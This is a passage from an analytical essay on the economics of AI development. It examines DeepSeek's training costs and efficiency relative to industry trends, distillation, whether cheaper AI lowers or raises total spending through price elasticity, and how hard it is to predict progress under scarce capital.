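R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero. Its extra training steps mainly made it better at following instructions, contest programming and giving answers people like. So most of the gain in mathematics came from the first $200,000, spent on training R1-Zero.

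RL for R1 was cheap partly because DeepSeek did so little of it. Before the company published its figures, Epoch AI estimated that the RL cost about $1 million, assuming about 100 times as many attempts as the 5.3 million that R1-Zero actually made. The reported cost was almost a third of that estimate, so each attempt must have cost far more than Epoch expected. This is probably partly because the answers were long and because chips are inefficient when generating text one token at a time.

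R1's reinforcement learning (RL) was also cheap because a program can check math answers almost instantly. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering, where checking takes much longer, and reports no large improvement over V3 on such tasks. Developers have since moved towards long tasks of that kind, so the cost of R1's RL is a poor guide to what RL costs now.

### Small models trained on R1's answers

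DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to train much smaller models that other companies had released. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these include versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. At the prices used earlier, that costs less than $2,000.

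DeepSeek also tried RL directly on a small model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the distilled model averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks, while the one trained with RL alone averaged 58.45. When the French developer Mistral made a similar comparison, the gap was under two points, so distillation's advantage over RL alone depends a lot on the teacher, the student and how well the developer does the RL.

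In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that, unlike the models trained with RL, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Distillation had apparently added abilities that the base model lacked. It can give a small developer a large gain for little money, but only if someone else has already trained a model like R1.

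### Ahead of the trend or on it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 nearly matched American models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, and that this was roughly in line with the existing trend. He was writing about a competitor and arguing for export controls, but his claim can be roughly checked.

Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. They cite an estimate that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, and they attribute a tenfold rate to Amodei. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an equally good model should have cost $15 million by the time of V3 at the first rate, or about $9.5 million at the second. V3 cost $5.6 million, which would put it ahead of both trends. But if Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was close to the faster trend. V3 also looks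 more ordinary because it was somewhat weaker than Sonnet at software engineering, and because Anthropic had finished training Sonnet some time before releasing it.

V3 looks more efficient when compared with Meta's models. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse, and Llama 3.1 405B took almost 12 times as much. But Meta's models used a dense design instead of a mixture of experts, so a developer with a better design could beat them easily. Epoch AI compared V3's base model with those of the leading American labs and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in efficiency. V3's efficiency was probably well ahead of that of other open-weight models and roughly on trend for the industry.

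Prices differed much more than costs did. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this 27-fold gap to OpenAI's profit margins, and Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was selling at cost. Patel and colleagues also point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, which received much less attention.

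### What R1 owed to OpenAI

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite, in November and R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's speed to the approach being new, when RL for reasoning still offered large gains for little compute. They expected catching up to take longer as developers spent more on RL.

OpenAI had shown that the approach worked and was worth pursuing, but it kept o1's method and full reasoning secret. DeepSeek had to work out its own method, though it already had the main component, an RL algorithm it had published in early 2024, months before o1. OpenAI therefore helped DeepSeek, but only to a limited extent. A company that knows a method exists doesn't have to find out whether it is worth looking for. That may be the most expensive part of research, although nobody has measured how much DeepSeek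 saved this way.

Patel and colleagues also believe that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. It denies adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pretraining.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that R1's reasoning was not simply copied, because DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. But RL can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally, and V3's base model had seen many worked solutions in its pretraining data, some of which probably came from OpenAI's models. No one has published a test that trains the same base model without those solutions, which would show how much they mattered. Anthropic's later accusations of copying concern newer DeepSeek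 models, so they don't show whether R1's reasoning was copied.

### Scarcity, talent and an existing fleet

The chip shortage seems to explain only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. A developer with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to work around slow links. But mixture of experts, compressed attention memory and RL that needs little compute would help any developer, and export controls don't explain why DeepSeek in particular developed them so well. Other Chinese companies faced the same controls, and universities have far fewer chips than DeepSeek.

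DeepSeek had other advantages. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the controls began, and funded DeepSeek when outside investors showed little interest. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025, reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million, and advertised jobs with unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. According to Patel and colleagues, a team needed several months and many chip-hours just to develop the method for compressing attention memory. Scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but its talent and the chips it already had made it possible to solve them.

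DeepSeek's chip shortage also differed from a capital tightening. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, said in a 2024 interview that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. A developer in a capital tightening would be allowed to buy the chips but would lack the money for them, and would struggle to pay its researchers as well.

### Larger runs and outside money

In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute, and that the company planned to scale up pretraining.

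It did so in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3, and would have cost about $16 million at V3's cost per operation. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months. On agent tasks, it did slightly worse than the best closed models.

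DeepSeek has kept making its models more efficient. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, uses 16 billion parameters per token when generating text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model is about as good as V4-Pro's, which needed 2.2 times as much compute less than five months earlier. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall about eightfold a year, not far from the sixfold estimate for the industry. One pair of models is weak evidence, but both come from the same developer, so differences between companies can't explain the gain.

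DeepSeek has cut the memory and computation needed for long texts even more. The main part of the information V4.1-Flash stores takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first model. For a million tokens, that is 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 390. Writing a token after a million earlier ones takes only about a quarter more arithmetic than writing one after 4,000. Agents that work with very long inputs need these savings most.

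Some of DeepSeek's recent progress came from post-training. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) reports that a July update to V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, scored far above the preview of V4-Pro on agent tasks. In post-training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek changed only the data, generating more tasks, environments and attempts, and used no new algorithms. The model matches closed frontier models on several standard agent benchmarks but still trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. An October version completes tasks faster and with shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

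DeepSeek has also started raising money. Its first outside funding round, in June 2026, brought in about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang put in a controlling share, and the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In October it raised about $15 billion more, nearly double the original target (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*). *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes this as part of an effort to keep up with Western frontier companies.

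Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that computing power was the central priority of the October round, and cites earlier reports of a large DeepSeek data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. Together, the two rounds would pay for about 4,000 training runs like V3's, but only about seven months of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

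### The four positions against this record

DeepSeek's record partly supports the view that better methods can substitute for capital. Such methods let it match known capabilities with far less compute, first with V3 and again with V4.1-Flash. But its record doesn't show that a developer can push the frontier forward without larger runs, because DeepSeek has not led the frontier in general capability and has not tried to do without larger runs.

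DeepSeek's behavior fits the complement view better. DeepSeek is the developer best known for efficiency, but it blamed a weakness on too little compute, tripled the compute for its next large model and then raised more than $22 billion. This doesn't prove that its methods would stop improving on fixed compute, since a company can want more chips even if it could progress without them. The effect of the new money will be better evidence. If it closes the gap with the frontier, a shortage of capital, and so of chips, probably held DeepSeek back. If the gap stays the same, something else matters more.

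The follower view explains the most. R1 came four months after o1, and DeepSeek was about six months behind the leaders at the start of 2025 and, by its own account, three to six months behind in April 2026. Between V3 and V4-Pro, its training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, while the frontier trend was fivefold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year for everyone, DeepSeek should have progressed at about 76% of the leaders' pace and been about 10 months behind by April 2026. Ideas and data from the leaders could explain why the gap was smaller, but so could a favorable choice of tests, since open-weight models generally trail by eight to ten months on private tests. Followers also contribute improvements of their own. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to adopt DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately, which would make the leaders more efficient too.

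The gap between DeepSeek and the leading labs is also much smaller in compute for final training runs than in total spending. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so V4-Pro's run may have used more than a tenth as much compute as those of some frontier models.

DeepSeek's record can't show whether a freeze would slow progress without stopping it, because the company's compute kept growing. DeepSeek improved steadily while its compute grew much more slowly than the leaders' did, which gives some support to the prediction of a slowdown rather than a stop. But throughout that time it could learn from leaders whose spending was rising fast, and a general shortage of capital would leave it less to learn from them.

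## Whether cheaper AI lowers spending or raises it

If better methods reduced the total money AI needs, a capital tightening would do less harm. But cheaper AI could also raise total spending, because people may respond to lower prices by using much more of it (the rebound effect). After DeepSeek released R1, many investors seem to have expected cheaper models to reduce demand for chips, but chip sales have risen so far.

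### When a lower price raises spending

Total spending is price times quantity, so it rises when the quantity people buy grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists describe buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which they buy more when the price falls by 1%. If that elasticity is a constant e and the price falls by a factor of k, then

use grows by a factor of k^e

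spending changes by a factor of k^(e − 1)

Roodman estimates that the price of a fixed AI capability falls 13-fold each year. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.2, a fall of that size raises use about 22-fold (13^1.2) and spending about 1.7-fold.

| Elasticity | Use grows | Spending, as a multiple of the old figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8-fold | 0.6 |
| 1 | 13-fold | 1 |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | 1.7 |
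| 1.5 | 47-fold | 3.6 |

The number of chips needed also depends on why the price fell. If each answer now takes a thirteenth of the computation, serving the customers in the 1.2 row requires about 1.7 times as many chips as before. If sellers instead accepted thinner margins, each answer takes as much computation as before, and serving those customers requires 22 times as many chips.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

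*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Several hosts often sell the same open model at different prices, which let the researchers separate the effect of price from that of quality. Their two best estimates were 1.08 and 1.11. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 13-fold price fall would raise spending by about 30%.

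Even that is probably too high for the market as a whole. When a host cuts its price, some customers switch to it from other hosts, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, but these shifts don't add to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a rebound in total spending is unlikely in the short run. OpenRouter's study, *State of AI* (2026), also describes overall demand as inelastic, though it finds some evidence that very cheap models led people to use more tokens in total.

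Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tried to use DeepSeek's arrival to measure the effect of a sudden price cut. They studied the eight weeks from January 20, 2025, but other sellers' list prices barely moved in that time. The same method gave similar results in every other eight-week window, so it was picking up ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models.

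Short-run estimates also miss the years that companies may need to reorganize work around AI. The long-run trend implies a much higher elasticity. According to Zhang and colleagues, the price of AI of a given quality fell 71% a year between 2024 and 2026, or about 3.4-fold, while revenue grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. The elasticity would be between 1.9 and 2.2 if lower prices had caused all of that growth, but some of it surely came from models doing work that earlier models couldn't do at any price. The short-run figures are probably too low for a period of several years, and the trend figure is too high. That leaves a wide range that may include 1, above which cheaper AI raises spending instead of lowering it.

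### Savings that go into better models

Buyers have used much of the saving to move to better models. As a result, while the quality-adjusted price fell 71% a year, the average price they paid per token fell only 17%. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price barely changed during 2025, while the capability index score of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

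*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar split between cheap and expensive models. Prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest group and every 1.55 years for the middle one. Prices for the most expensive group show almost no trend, largely because those that reason at length cost so much more.

Developers face a similar choice, which is easy to confuse with the rebound effect. If a new method halves the cost of a training run, a developer can keep the savings or spend as much as before to train a better model. If it trains the better model, its spending doesn't fall, even if customers don't buy more tokens. Which option is better for the developer depends on how much more the better model would earn, not on the price elasticity.

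On OpenRouter, a developer would earn a lot more by improving its model than by cutting the price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price is associated with a share of use about 1.6 times as large, and raising its capability by one standard deviation with a share about 15 times as large. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year, mostly because rivals release better models. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, so these rates would be too high for large companies with long contracts. Still, a developer that kept its savings while its rivals reinvested theirs would soon have an outdated product.

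This pressure might weaken if capital became scarce for all developers. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a product loses share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. If rivals improved half as fast, the product would keep about 20% of its share after a year instead of 4%, and its developer would have longer to recover the cost of training. If only one developer ran short of money, it would not get this extra time.

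### The market fall of January 2025

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Broadcom fell more than 19%, and the chipmaker TSMC more than 15%, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, whose data center businesses depend on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%.

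The four largest US buyers of AI infrastructure (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) had capital expenditures of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhang and colleagues cite plans of about $325 billion for that year from the four largest US cloud providers. If these are the same four companies, they spent about a quarter more than planned.

They plan to spend much more in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or up to $740 billion in all. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

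Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $57.0 billion, up 62% from a year earlier (Nvidia, 2025). That implies about $35 billion in the same quarter of 2024, shortly before the fall, so quarterly revenue more than tripled in two years. Nvidia expects about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

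Chip demand boomed over the next two years, contrary to the expectations of investors who had sold Nvidia shares, but this doesn't prove that cheap models caused the boom. DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on the industry's existing efficiency trend, so it gave the big buyers little reason to plan for more or fewer chips. Nobody knows what they would have spent without DeepSeek. Models also got much better at long tasks such as software engineering over the same two years, which could have raised demand for chips even at constant prices.

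By late 2026 investors had the opposite worry. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern about heavy AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of the five biggest spenders except Microsoft, a group that includes SpaceX, invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies in that position have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. The economist Aleksandar Tomic warned that their borrowing could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. A strong enough rebound in AI spending could therefore help make capital scarcer.

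### More tokens and tighter budgets

Weekly use on the OpenRouter marketplace grew almost 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026, though some of that growth came from OpenRouter winning customers. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reports that use in China has passed 140 trillion tokens a day after a thousandfold increase.

Much of the growth in token use comes from agents. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. But agents mostly reread text that the provider may have cached, so token counts overstate the growth in computation.

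As AI bills rose in 2026, companies began to economize. In June, The Straits Times' *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026) described a move away from "tokenmaxxing", the idea that employees should use as many tokens as possible. The same month, Morales's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026) reported that firms were turning to Chinese and open models to make their budgets last. According to Martindale's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), mid-range models now offer about 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost. A company that switched all its work to them could use six times as many tokens without spending more.

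A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens whatever their price has an elasticity of exactly 1, so when the price falls it uses more tokens but spends the same amount. If most large customers set budgets like this, cheaper tokens would no longer raise total spending unless the budgets grew for some other reason. Agents put upward pressure on spending because they can use many times more tokens on the same job. Ferreira (2026), in *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*, calls this "token amplification" and notes that costs can still spiral while models get more efficient.

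Past use may also be a poor guide because many customers didn't pay the full price. Morales reports that a heavy user of a $200 ChatGPT subscription could get up to $14,000 of use at OpenAI's per-token prices. Flat-rate subscribers pay nothing for an extra question until they reach their plan's limits. If investors became less willing to cover such losses, developers would have to raise prices or tighten the limits.

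The same formula applies when prices rise. If prices doubled across the industry and the elasticity were 1.2, use would fall by 56% and revenue by 13%. If it were 0.8, use would fall by 43% and revenue would rise by 15%. In both cases developers would need far fewer chips to serve customers and could use some of the freed chips for research, so higher prices might be one of the less harmful ways to get through a shortage. A single developer that doubled its prices would do much worse, because its customers could switch to competitors.

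### Capability compared with spending

Models have clearly become more capable without larger final training runs, as GPT-5 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models showed. But the size of the final training run is only one measure of capital, and broader measures kept rising. The table combines trends from Epoch AI with the figures above, and the periods they cover match only roughly.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
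|---|---|---|
| Compute for frontier training runs | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | up to 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Nvidia's revenue | 1.8-fold | late 2024 to late 2026 |
| Capital spending by the four largest buyers | 1.7-fold | 2024 to 2026 |
| Best score on Epoch's capability index | 14 points | since September 2024 |

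The two developers' spending has grown much faster than the industry's. They have taken a growing share of the world's AI compute, so frontier progress has depended on compute growing faster than the industry total.

There is some evidence that each dollar now buys more progress. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, about their usual pace. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Each doubling of spending therefore came with almost twice as much improvement as before. The comparison is rough, and costs then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

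A better return on each doubling would soften a tightening, but it wouldn't make progress independent of money.

### The trouble with learning from years of plenty

Nobody has seen frontier AI develop while capital was scarce. Since 2020, spending and efficiency have risen together, so no one can tell from the record how much progress either would have produced alone.

A simple example shows how serious this is. Suppose that the capability score rises by

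b × (doublings of spending) + m

points a year, where b is the gain from each doubling and m is the gain from better methods that would have arrived anyway. Spending that grows fourfold a year doubles twice, and the score rises by 14 points. One explanation is that b is 7 and m is zero, so progress would stop if spending stopped growing. Another is that b is zero and m is 14, so progress would continue at full speed. If b is 3.5 and m is 7, half of the pace would survive. All three fit the record perfectly. More data from years like these wouldn't help to choose between them.

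Spending on chips can improve models, but better models also bring in revenue and attract investors, which pays for more chips. Capability and spending would therefore rise together even if the latest chips had contributed little to the latest models. Efficiency makes cause and effect harder to separate, because a method that makes AI cheaper to run can raise profits and so pay for the next data center.

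The industry might also economize more than past trends suggest, since a shortage of capital would give developers and customers more reason to save. But it might economize less if past savings depended on experiments that developers could no longer afford.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need a period in which spending and efficiency moved in different directions. OpenAI's two years without larger pretraining runs don't qualify, because its total spending on compute kept growing.

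### Chinese developers as a partial test

One reply is that China has been a test case for years, since its developers have stayed within months of the American leaders on most public benchmarks despite export controls. Du estimates a 63-fold gap in training costs between US and Chinese firms and attributes it to better model designs, because the price per operation didn't differ significantly.

This is probably the best real-world evidence that developers can make do with much less, but Du's explanation is only one of several. If both groups pay about the same per operation, the Chinese firms must have used far fewer operations. Better designs could explain that, but so could distillation or less capable models.

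A steady lag is also weak evidence about the effects of a freeze. Suppose one developer always has a tenth of another's compute, and both double their compute every six months. The smaller developer will trail by a constant number of months whether efficiency contributes a lot to progress or nothing. Tighter capital would slow the growth of compute, which is different from having less compute that grows at the same rate.

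Chinese developers' compute has grown too. DeepSeek's largest training runs grew about 2.2-fold a year between V3 and V4-Pro, and China needs many chips to process 140 trillion tokens a day. Moonshot undercut American rivals on price in July 2026 with Kimi K3, but as Martindale (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of hardware to run at scale. A fuller test would need developers whose compute had stopped growing and who had no more advanced rivals to copy.
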